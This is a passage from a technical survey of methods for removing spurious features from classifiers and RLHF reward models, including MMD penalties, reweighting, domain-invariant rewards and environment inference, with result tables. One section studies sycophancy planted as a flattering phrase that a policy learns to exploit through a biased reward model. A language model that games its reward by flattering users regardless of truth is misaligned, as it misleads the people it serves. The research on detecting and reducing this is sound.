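| Model | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Loss, 85% (training) | Loss, 50% | Loss, 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Zero marginal penalty | 0.29 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
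| Zero conditional penalty | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The conditional penalty gives the same loss at every rate. The marginal penalty does better than the conditional one in the test, but only because the test reverses the link with X2. At rates of 50% and 85% it does worse, and its loss changes with the strength of the spurious link, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

### What holds when the data change

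Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss among such models in new data. This holds if the new data differ from the training data only in how the common cause or the selection links Z to the label. For example, books might be rare in training but common in use. The causal graph and the proportions of the labels have to stay the same.

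The guarantee needs no further assumptions when the label influences the text. When the text influences the label, the link must be purely spurious, and if it comes from a common cause, the effects of $X_{\perp Z}$ and of that cause on the label must also be additive. If they interacted, $X_{\perp Z}$ could predict the label differently in each setting, and training in one setting would not reveal how it predicts the label in another.

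The guarantee applies only to models that are exactly counterfactually invariant, and a small MMD in training doesn't establish that.

The best counterfactually invariant model need not be the best model overall, because it must ignore everything that Z influences, even where this helps in every setting. Veitch and colleagues give an extreme case in which the label and Z are both binary and the input is 1 only when both are 1. An input of 1 then proves that the label is 1, wherever the data come from. But because Z influences the input, a counterfactually invariant model must ignore it and output a constant. They show that this disadvantage disappears if the link between Z and the label is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label. The invariant model is then the best choice for the worst case.

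In their example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is therefore more helpful. A model strictly invariant to enthusiasm would have to ignore the extra detail. Likewise, a reward model invariant to length could not reward details that only a longer answer has room for.

### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues first tested an artificial factor. They attached one of two suffixes to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, then selected reviews so that the suffix matched the star rating only 30% of the time. Because the rating influences the text, the conditional penalty should be the right one here. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The conditional penalty reduced this to 1.4% of reviews, with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and achieving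 a low rate with that penalty reduced accuracy.

They also used sentiment as the factor, again with the star rating as its proxy, in two tasks. In one, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, so the text influenced the label. In the other, it predicted whether the product was tagged as clothing, so the label influenced the text. To measure sensitivity, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The appropriate penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty, much as it gave X2 a negative weight in the small data set.

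The accuracy results followed the same pattern. In the training data, sentiment matched the label 30% of the time. As this rate rose in the test data, models trained without a penalty became much less accurate, and on the helpfulness task they did worse than guessing when the rate reached 80%. Models trained with the appropriate penalty lost less accuracy, but were slightly less accurate on data like the training data.

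In these tests, the researchers set the strength of the link themselves. Their last experiment used a link that occurs naturally in MNLI, where annotators often used negation words when writing a sentence to contradict another. The researchers took the presence of a negation word as Z, divided the data by label and Z, and measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty weight was too high, the model gave every example the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

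The MMD penalty doesn't need the link between negation and contradiction to vary across MNLI's genres, whereas IRM does when it uses those genres as environments. To apply the penalty, though, the researchers had to know about negation words and list them in advance.

### Reweighting before the penalty

A conditional penalty has to divide each batch by label as well as by Z, which leaves fewer examples in each group. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid this by changing the weights of the training examples so that a marginal penalty becomes appropriate. They assume that the label and Z both influence the input, that neither causes the other, and that the input contains all the information needed to recover the features that the label produces. Each example gets the weight

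$$u(y,z) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,\,Z=z)}$$

which makes rare combinations of label and factor count for more. In the reweighted data, the label and Z are independent.

When X2 is used as Z in the small data set, examples where X2 matches the label get a weight of 0.59, and the others get 3.33. X2 then matches the label in half of the weighted data, so it no longer predicts the label. X1 equals 1 in half of the weighted examples at each value of X2, so its marginal penalty falls from 0.1225 to zero.

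The full objective applies the weights to both the loss and the penalty. It compares the model's internal representation $\phi(x)$, from which a final classifier $h$ makes the prediction:

$$\min_{h,\phi}\ \sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big) + \alpha\,\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2\big(P^u_{\phi\mid Z=0},\ P^u_{\phi\mid Z=1}\big)$$

With unlimited data, reweighting alone would be enough. In a finite sample it is noisy, because a few examples carry much of the weight. In the small data set, the 15% of examples in which X2 and the label disagree carry half the weight, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of half as many examples. The MMD penalty offsets some of this noise by limiting how much the model can use Z.

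Makar and colleagues make the benefit precise for linear models with a limit $A$ on the size of the weights. They split the input into the direction in which Z shifts its average and everything else. Let $B_\perp$ and $B_\parallel$ be the largest sizes of these two parts, and $\Delta$ the shift itself. For data in which the label and Z are already independent, they compare upper bounds on the model's capacity to fit noise in $n$ examples:

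$$\frac{A\sqrt{B_\parallel^2+B_\perp^2}}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ without the penalty,}\qquad \frac{A\,B_\parallel+\tau B_\perp/\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ when the MMD is at most } \tau$$

If $B_\parallel$ is 3, $B_\perp$ is 4 and the MMD is zero, the bound drops from $5A/\sqrt n$ to $3A/\sqrt n$. The first bound needs nearly three times as many examples to reach the same value. The actual errors may not differ by this much, because these are only upper bounds, but the comparison explains why the penalty could help even when Z is unrelated to the label in training.

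A second result bounds the loss when the link between Z and the label changes. If the MMD in the reweighted data is at most $\tau$, the loss under any such change exceeds the loss in the reweighted data by less than $2\tau$. The result requires that the representation determine the label exactly and that the kernel meet a technical condition. Noisy labels violate the first requirement, as they would in the small data set.

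Without reweighting, the penalty conflicts with accuracy. Makar and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the best invariant predictor in this case has an MMD above zero, so a strict penalty excludes it. The penalty of 0.1225 on X1 is an example.

The penalty can also overfit, leaving the MMD close to zero on the training data but not on new data. To choose settings, Makar and colleagues therefore measure the weighted MMD on held-out data, discard any model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, and pick the most accurate of the rest.

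They tested the method on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. When the background matched the type of bird 90% of the time in training, the weighted penalty outperformed the other methods, especially when test data differed most from training data. Removing parts of the method showed that weighting the penalty during training contributed most. When background and bird were unrelated in training, the penalty still improved performance, as the linear theory predicts.

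The second test was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays with the patient's sex as Z. In training, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the shifted test, half of each sex had pneumonia:

| Method | Shifted test | Same as training |
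|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conditional MMD | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unweighted MMD | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting without MMD | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| ERM | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| V-REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Reweighting raised the score in the shifted test by 0.07 over ERM, and the MMD penalty added another 0.06. The first gain is less certain than the second, because ERM's low scores may partly reflect unstable training. ERM should do well on data like the training data, where sex still predicts pneumonia, but it scored 0.15 below reweighting on such data. With only five runs per method, its standard errors were also about 0.06 in both tests, compared with less than 0.01 for the weighted MMD.

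The conditional penalty also suits this causal structure, but it did worse here than in Veitch and colleagues' experiments. Makar and colleagues suspect that noise in small batches is the reason. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples, or about 256 in each of four equal groups. A batch of 64 would have about 16 per group, and fewer for rare combinations.

Both approaches need every combination of label and factor to occur in training. If all the cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, the weights for the missing combinations would be undefined, and neither label would have two backgrounds to compare. Makar and colleagues developed their method for a single factor with two values. For more values, they suggest either comparing all pairs or using a related kernel measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. They acknowledge that the designer must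 know the factor beforehand, and suggest finding candidates with tools that show which parts of an input a model relies on.

### Adversarial removal and direct edits

Veitch and colleagues note that adversarial methods, like the MMD, can in principle enforce independence. A second network is trained to predict Z from the main model's representation, while the main model is trained to make this prediction fail. Both methods look for a function that distinguishes the groups. A kernel gives a formula for that function, whereas the second network has to learn it while the main model keeps changing. If the second network fails, the representation may no longer contain Z, or the network may not have trained well enough. However, the adversarial method can handle a continuous factor such as length without bins, and it doesn't need a kernel bandwidth.

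The choice between marginal and conditional independence remains. In the small data set, a network given only X1 can predict X2 correctly 67.5% of the time, so marginal adversarial training would also discourage the use of X1. A network that is also given the label can predict X2 correctly 85% of the time from the label alone, and X1 doesn't improve that accuracy.

Another option is to edit each input and require the same prediction for the original and the edited version. This enforces counterfactual invariance directly, but it depends on edits that change only the factor, which Veitch and colleagues consider hard to obtain for text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to make these edits when the classifier is in use. To change the gender in a biography, for example, the model would rewrite the names and pronouns but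 keep the description of the person's work. The method builds on Makar and colleagues' causal assumptions, and it still requires the designer to know the spurious factor and all its possible values.

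## What have MMD penalties achieved in reward models?

The first remedies for spurious features in reward models dealt only with length. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the preference data by length and subtracting a length penalty from the reward. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two linear outputs, one for quality and one for length, and uses only the quality output to train the language model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a large reward model alongside a small one that receives noisy text. The small model is meant to absorb the effect of length, and they discard it after training. Other methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of each preference to the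 difference in length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10–40% shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a curve to the relation between length and score, which earlier methods had either not modelled or assumed was linear.

Designers can apply an MMD penalty to any factor they can measure. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Chicago, applied one to length, a flattering phrase, review topic and demographic group.

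### The causal reward model

The method starts from a causal diagram of how preference data arise. The prompt and answer determine a true reward, which influences the annotator's choice. The spurious factor Z influences part of the text, and a direct arrow from Z to the choice represents annotators who favour long answers because they are long. An ordinary reward model learns from both routes to the choice. In the diagram, the part of the text that Z does not influence is independent of Z, which is the condition for using a marginal penalty. Real data may not fit the diagram. If a stronger language model wrote some of the answers, and its answers were longer and more accurate, the penalty would also penalise the reward model for rewarding accuracy.

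The training objective adds this penalty, in the binned form from the previous section, to the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper calls this penalty "unconditional". The researchers also tested a conditional version that compares the bins separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones. They did so for the practical reason that the aim is usually to make the language model produce the preferred kind of answer, and did not derive this version from the diagram.

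The paper's text applies the MMD penalty to the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, but its formula applies it to the final score. If the representation has the same distribution in every bin, so does the score, because the score is computed from the representation. Matching only the score distributions is a weaker constraint, because the representation may still record length, and later training could bring length back into the score. But the representation's distribution is much harder to estimate from a small batch, because a representation typically has thousands of dimensions.

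If the penalty applies to the score and uses a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth, the model can also reduce the penalty by shrinking every score. Dividing all the scores by ten almost eliminates the penalty but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Only the Bradley-Terry loss counteracts this, because it rises as the gaps between scores shrink.

Another difficulty is that the marginal penalty compares answers to different prompts, whereas a preference is between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 0 and 1, and another has answers of 200 and 300 tokens, with scores of −1 and 0. The longer answer scores one point higher for both prompts, yet the average score is 0 at every length. With a Gaussian kernel of suitable bandwidth, the penalty would still detect that the scores are more spread out at 200 tokens, but with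 a very wide kernel it would detect almost nothing.

### Sycophancy as a planted phrase

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the truth. To create a controlled version of it, the researchers used 1,727 examples in which the user suggests the correct answer to a question but expresses doubt. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on the preferred answers and some general conversations, then trained it against each reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

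The researchers sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and checked whether all 50 contained the phrase. With an ordinary reward model, this happened on 92.67% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced the share to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%, averaged over three runs of PPO. The theorem by Veitch and colleagues would also favour the conditional penalty here, because the researchers added the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred.

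But the measure probably exaggerates the improvement, because a language model that used the phrase in 49 of every 50 answers could score 0%. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a score of 92.67% would mean a 99.8% chance per answer, and 19.78% would mean a 96.8% chance. The actual drop in the phrase's use could be much larger if the model stopped using it entirely on some prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many individual answers contained it.

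It is also doubtful whether the test measures sycophancy. The user's suggestion was correct in these prompts, so "Yes, you are right" was true. A model that agreed using different wording would pass. The test also doesn't show whether the models would agree with a user who was wrong.

### Length

To study length bias, the researchers used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with pairs of answers. They varied the number of bins (10, 20 or 30), the penalty weight (from 0.1 to 100) and the strength of PPO's drift penalty, which gave 60 combinations. They also trained 56 baseline models with an ordinary reward model, varying the drift penalty, the learning rate and an explicit length penalty. Tuning the baseline makes the comparison fairer.

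The paper compares each model's answers with those of the same model before PPO. Both versions of the MMD penalty had higher smoothed win rates than the ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and they were still ahead when only the best trade-offs were compared. The paper presents these results in plots without a table, so the gain is hard to quantify.

In a separate test, the researchers had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. The higher the penalty weight, the more the models favoured shorter answers. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in length bias, which is right as long as some preference for long answers remains. Once that preference is gone, raising the weight further would create a bias towards short answers. The marginal penalty caused a similar reversal in the previous section's small data set, where it gave the spurious feature a negative weight.

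The bins may also have held too few answers for reliable estimates. A batch contained 128 pairs, or 256 answers, so each of the thirty bins would hold about nine. The conditional version separates preferred from rejected answers, which leaves about four of each per bin. There would be fewer still if each of the eight processors calculated the penalty on its own 16 pairs.

### Topics in reviews

The third experiment was about concept bias, where a model associates a topic with a label. The researchers filtered reviews from Yelp, the film site IMDB and Amazon's shoe department so that every positive review in a training set involved one topic, such as food. They turned sentiment classification into a preference task by making the correct label ("positive" or "negative") the preferred answer and the other the rejected one.

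They measured accuracy on reviews with and without the topic, along with a bias score that is zero when the topic doesn't push the model towards either label. The table averages the results over the three topics in each data set. Accuracy is for reviews that contain the topic, and bias is the average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign:

| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, marginal | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, marginal | Bias, conditional |
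|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty had the lowest average bias on all three data sets, but on IMDB it reduced accuracy for reviews that mention music from 73.98% to 55.73%, not far above chance on a balanced set. Random guessing would also show no bias, so the low bias score there is weak evidence of success. The marginal penalty raised accuracy on IMDB but removed only about a third of the bias, and on Amazon it reduced bias without improving accuracy. The researchers leave this trade-off to future work.

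A reward model could also satisfy the penalty while relying entirely on the topic. Suppose it scores "positive" at +1 and "negative" at −1 when a review mentions food, and does the opposite when a review doesn't. Each review contributes both answers to the training data, so half the scores are +1 and half are −1 whether or not the review mentions food, and the marginal penalty on the scores is zero. If food appears in all the positive training reviews and none of the negative ones, every preferred answer scores +1 and every rejected answer −1, so the conditional penalty is also zero. Negative reviews that mention food would make the conditional penalty positive, but the marginal penalty would stay at zero.

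This is the coin-flip problem from the previous section, in which changing Z reverses the prediction but leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The large gains on Yelp may therefore come from something other than equal score distributions, such as a penalty on the representation or a more stable PPO run. The paper does not report variation between runs for this experiment, which makes the source of the gains harder to identify.

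### Demographic groups

For discrimination, the researchers selected 35,567 examples that contain demographic words from HH-RLHF, a data set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They divided these into 60 bins by combining four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. The test was Discrim-eval, a set of questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Explicit questions state the person's age, race and gender, while implicit ones give an age and a name that suggests the rest. The scores estimate how strongly these attributes affect the decision, so lower is better:

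| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.007 | 0.334 | 0.171 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| PPO, marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| PPO, conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |

The marginal penalty halved the overall score relative to the ordinary reward model and had little effect on the general quality of the answers, as rated by GPT-4o. But the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender in implicit questions from 0.181 to 0.264, and both penalties raised the effect of age in explicit questions from 0.007 to 0.018.

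The bins also show how many decisions go into naming a factor. The researchers identified groups by keywords, and their "white" group includes the words "european" and "middle eastern". Words such as "old" and "black" often don't refer to people. The researchers also selected data using keywords for nationality and religion, but neither had bins, so the penalty did not apply to them directly. The test didn't measure them either.

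### One factor at a time

*Beyond Reward Hacking* contrasts its method with those built for a single bias, and claims that it mitigates a "broad spectrum" of spurious correlations. The experiments support a narrower claim, because each one penalised one factor and measured that same factor. None, for instance, trained a reward model against length and then tested it for sycophancy. A designer could choose to penalise a broad range of factors, but the results give no evidence of protection against a bias the designer leaves out.

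A longer list also makes the penalty harder to calculate. Sixty bins already require 1,770 pairwise comparisons. Combining them with 20 length bins and the presence or absence of a phrase would give 2,400 groups, far more than the number of answers in a batch. Summing a separate penalty for each factor would avoid this, but it would not control for combinations, such as long answers that also flatter the user.

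### Tests by other researchers

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used the MMD penalty as a baseline for their own method, which needs no list of spurious features. Their first test used mathematics problems, with length as the named feature. Their second used conversations where they had added "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, the phrase was equally common in both.

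Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ran similar tests of a planted phrase and of topics in shoe reviews. Their prompts included some in which the user's suggestion was wrong, which the original sycophancy experiment lacked. They varied the strength of the spurious link in the test data and recorded each method's worst accuracy:

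| Test | Ordinary | MMD penalty | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: length, familiar problems | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Yang and colleagues: length, new problem sets | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Yang and colleagues: phrase, familiar conversations | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Yang and colleagues: phrase, new data sets | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Ng and colleagues: phrase, worst case | 47% | 54% | 63% |
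| Ng and colleagues: topic, worst case | 31% | 34% | 60% |

The penalty helped in every test, most clearly against the phrase used by Yang and colleagues. With the phrase absent from both training and test data, the ordinary reward model scored 70.6% on familiar conversations and 59.7% on new data sets. The penalty recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to the phrase. ODIN, adapted to the phrase, did almost as well, scoring 66.7% and 57.5%.

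The gains from controlling length were much smaller. The ordinary reward models in this test tended to score longer solutions lower, the opposite of the usual bias. An MMD penalty can reduce a length bias in either direction, whereas subtracting a fixed amount per token would have made this one worse. Yang and colleagues grouped answers by length and measured how much the average normalised score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.09 with the MMD penalty, 0.12 with ODIN and 0.03 with their own method.

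On topics, the penalty did worse than random scoring, which had a worst-case accuracy of 49%, even though Ng and colleagues used whichever of five penalty weights performed best. The loophole in the review task may explain the result, because they tied one topic to positive reviews and another to negative ones. Another possible reason is that they trained only a small network on BERT text embeddings, so the penalty had less scope to change what the model learned than it did with Llama-3.

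All these figures come from researchers presenting a competing method, so they had little reason to get the best results from the MMD penalty. Even so, the figures are consistent with the original paper's finding that the penalty reduces reliance on a named factor, though the reduction often appears to be partial.

### Naming the domain instead of the feature

A designer may know that a reward model will be used on a new kind of data without knowing which features will differ. Wu and Choudhury's *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats the domain itself as the factor to remove. Their method, DIAL, uses preference pairs from a source domain, such as English, and text without preference labels from a target domain, such as Korean.

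DIAL trains a language model with two outputs. One is the usual reward, which is trained on the source preferences. The other is a critic, which is trained to maximise the difference between its average scores for texts from the two domains, subject to a limit on how steeply its scores can change. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, which serves the same purpose as the MMD but uses this limit on steepness in place of a kernel. The language model learns representations that make the distance small, so the two domains become hard to tell apart.

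Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

where $\epsilon_S$ is the error in the source domain, $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. Strictly, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of the prompts and answers themselves, which training can't change. What DIAL reduces is the distance between their representations. Matching these does not ensure that two texts with the same representation deserve the same reward, and in principle good answers in one domain could end up matched with bad answers in the other.

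In the experiments, which used Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, DIAL improved on a reward model that had learned only from the source domain. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the rank correlation with human essay scores:

| Transfer | Source preferences only | DIAL | Trained on target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
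| Formal to noisy text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full data set | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as a model trained on preferences in the target language. On essays, it closed only a small part of the gap, and a simpler baseline that also trained the model to reproduce the preferred source answers reached 0.562.

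Like IRM, DIAL requires only a record of where each example came from, not a list of the features that differ. But IRM rejects features whose link to the label changes between environments, while DIAL discourages the use of features whose frequency differs between domains, whether or not they are spurious. If English and Korean answers had the same distribution of lengths and the English annotators preferred long answers, DIAL would not discourage the use of length, and the reward model could carry that bias over into Korean.

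## Can the data alone show which features are spurious?

Recording environments or naming spurious factors takes time and foresight, so several research groups have tried to use only the inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general, because two processes with different invariant features can produce the same training data.

### One data set, two explanations

Their example is the small data set from the first section after its two environments have been pooled. In one process that produces it, X1 influences the label and the label influences X2, at the rates given earlier, so X1 is the invariant feature. In the other process, X2 is a fair coin and the label copies X2 85% of the time. X1 then copies the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2, so X2 is the invariant feature and X1 is spurious. The table gives the share of examples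 of each kind:

| | X1 invariant, env. 1 | X1 invariant, env. 2 | X2 invariant, env. 1 | X2 invariant, env. 2 | Pooled, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 both match Y | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Only X1 matches Y | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Only X2 matches Y | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither matches Y | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

A learner given only the pooled data can't distinguish the two processes, so it will treat them the same way. If it follows X2, its accuracy falls to 10% when the first process reverses the link between X2 and the label, and the same happens with X1 under the second process. Ignoring both features avoids this drop but is no better than guessing. If the environments were kept separate, IRM would select the right feature in each case.

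The general theorem says that a second process of this kind exists for any pooled distribution. Write $X_v$ for the invariant features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. The proof draws the spurious features first, then the label given those features, and then the invariant features given both:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s) = P(X_v,X_s,Y)$$

The product equals the original distribution, but the label now depends directly on the features that used to be spurious. If there are several invariant features, the proof makes only one of them spurious and leaves the rest unchanged.

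More data or a larger network would not help, because the theorem holds even with exact knowledge of the pooled distribution. However, the two processes need not be equally plausible. Anyone who knows how people label handwritten digits would reject a process in which ink colour determines the label. A method can therefore succeed by adding an assumption about which features are spurious, if that assumption is true of the data. It can also use information recorded alongside the inputs and labels.

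### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Methods without environment labels often start by training an ordinary model that is meant to learn the spurious feature. If it does, its mistakes should show in which examples that feature fails to predict the label.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use this idea to construct environments for IRM. Their method, EIIL, trains a first model with ERM and holds it fixed. It then searches for the division of the data that maximises this model's IRMv1 penalty, and trains a new model with IRM or a similar method on the resulting environments.

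In the small data set, ERM relies on X2. The most revealing division puts the examples where X2 matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. X2 is then right 100% of the time in one environment and never in the other, a much larger difference than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. X1 is right 75% of the time in both, so IRM keeps X1. On Colored MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4% on the test set, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, but the gap is within the variation between runs.

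EIIL assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature. If that model relied on X1 instead, the same procedure would make X1 look unstable and IRM would discard it. Creager and colleagues showed this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of labels were flipped. When less than 10% were flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour, so ERM learned the shape and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when its first model was programmed to use only colour.

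In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one, and that a network therefore learns it first. They tested this on images in which each digit had its own colour 99% of the time. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.3% on images with balanced colours, while one trained on unbiased images scored 96.4%. A network trained to name the colour scored almost 100% whichever images it was trained on. The correlation between digit and colour was the same in both tasks, but it hurt accuracy only when colour was the spurious feature.

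Their method, LfF, trains two networks together. The first uses a loss that gives more influence to examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the spurious feature. The second gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss on that example and $\ell_D$ is the second's. Suppose that the first network gives the right label a probability of 95% for a cow on grass, and the second gives it 70%. The weight is then 0.13. For a cow on a beach, probabilities of 10% and 50% would give a weight of 0.77, so the second network learns mainly from pictures where the background misleads. On the coloured digits, this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%.

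In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure, JTT. They train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model that counts each of those examples several times. The method assumes that early mistakes fall mainly on examples where the spurious link fails. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the mistakes.

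They compared these methods with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever labelled group has the highest loss. In Waterbirds, each group is a combination of bird type and background. The other tasks were recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, natural language inference on MNLI, and detecting toxic comments in CivilComments. The spurious features were gender, negation words and mentions of demographic groups respectively. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

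| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. But Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled examples gave about the same result on Waterbirds as the full set. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know about the spurious correlation to label those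 examples.

The small data set shows why JTT is sensitive to its settings. A first model that follows X2 gets 15% of the examples wrong. If the designer counts each of these 5.7 times when training the second model, X2 matches the label in half of the weighted data and stops being useful. If the designer counts each of them 20 times, X2 matches the label in only 22%, so the second model would learn to use X2 in reverse. The right weight depends on the strength of the spurious link, which the designer can't measure without knowing the spurious feature.

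### Exchanging shape and colour

Lin and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions are wrong. They built a second version of Colored MNIST, called MCOLOR, from the process in which X2 is invariant. The label now follows the colour 85% of the time, and the digit's shape is the spurious feature. Shape matches the label 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test:

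| Test accuracy | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (shape invariant) | MCOLOR (colour invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL discarded colour and kept shape on both data sets, which was right for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. Its training accuracy was similar on the two, at 72.5% and 74.0% respectively, so a developer would have had no warning of the failure. ERM relied mainly on colour in both cases. Only IRM did well on both, because the environment labels contained the information that the pooled data lacked.

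LfF's 21.2% on Colored MNIST is harder to explain, because colour should be easier to learn than shape there, as the method assumes. One possible reason is label noise. A quarter of the labels in this data set don't match the digit's shape, so many of the examples that the first network fits poorly may train the second network incorrectly.

### Using time, place and other records

Many data sets come with information that nobody gathered as environment labels, such as the time and place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses such an auxiliary variable $A$ to learn the environments and the model together. (Their paper calls this variable Z, but it is not a spurious factor to be removed.) A function $\rho$ reads only $A$ and gives each example a share in each of $K$ environments. The objective is

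$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho_k}(w,\Phi)-R_{\rho_k}(w_k,\Phi)\big]$$

where $R$ is the average loss and $R_{\rho_k}$ is the part of it that falls in environment $k$. The bracket compares the shared classifier $w$ with a classifier $w_k$ fitted to that environment alone. If the representation $\Phi$ contains only invariant features, a separate classifier brings no improvement and the penalty is zero. The function $\rho$ searches for the division that makes the penalty as large as possible.

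Suppose the date of collection separates the two environments of the small data set, and X1 is the invariant feature. A model that uses X2 then has an average loss of 0.423 with one shared classifier and 0.413 with separate ones, so its penalty is the difference, 0.010. A model that uses X1 has no penalty, but its loss is 0.140 higher. ZIN therefore selects X1 over X2 only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 14.

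Two conditions determine whether ZIN can find the invariant features:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on $A$ gives further information about the label. Otherwise, ZIN would penalise an invariant feature.
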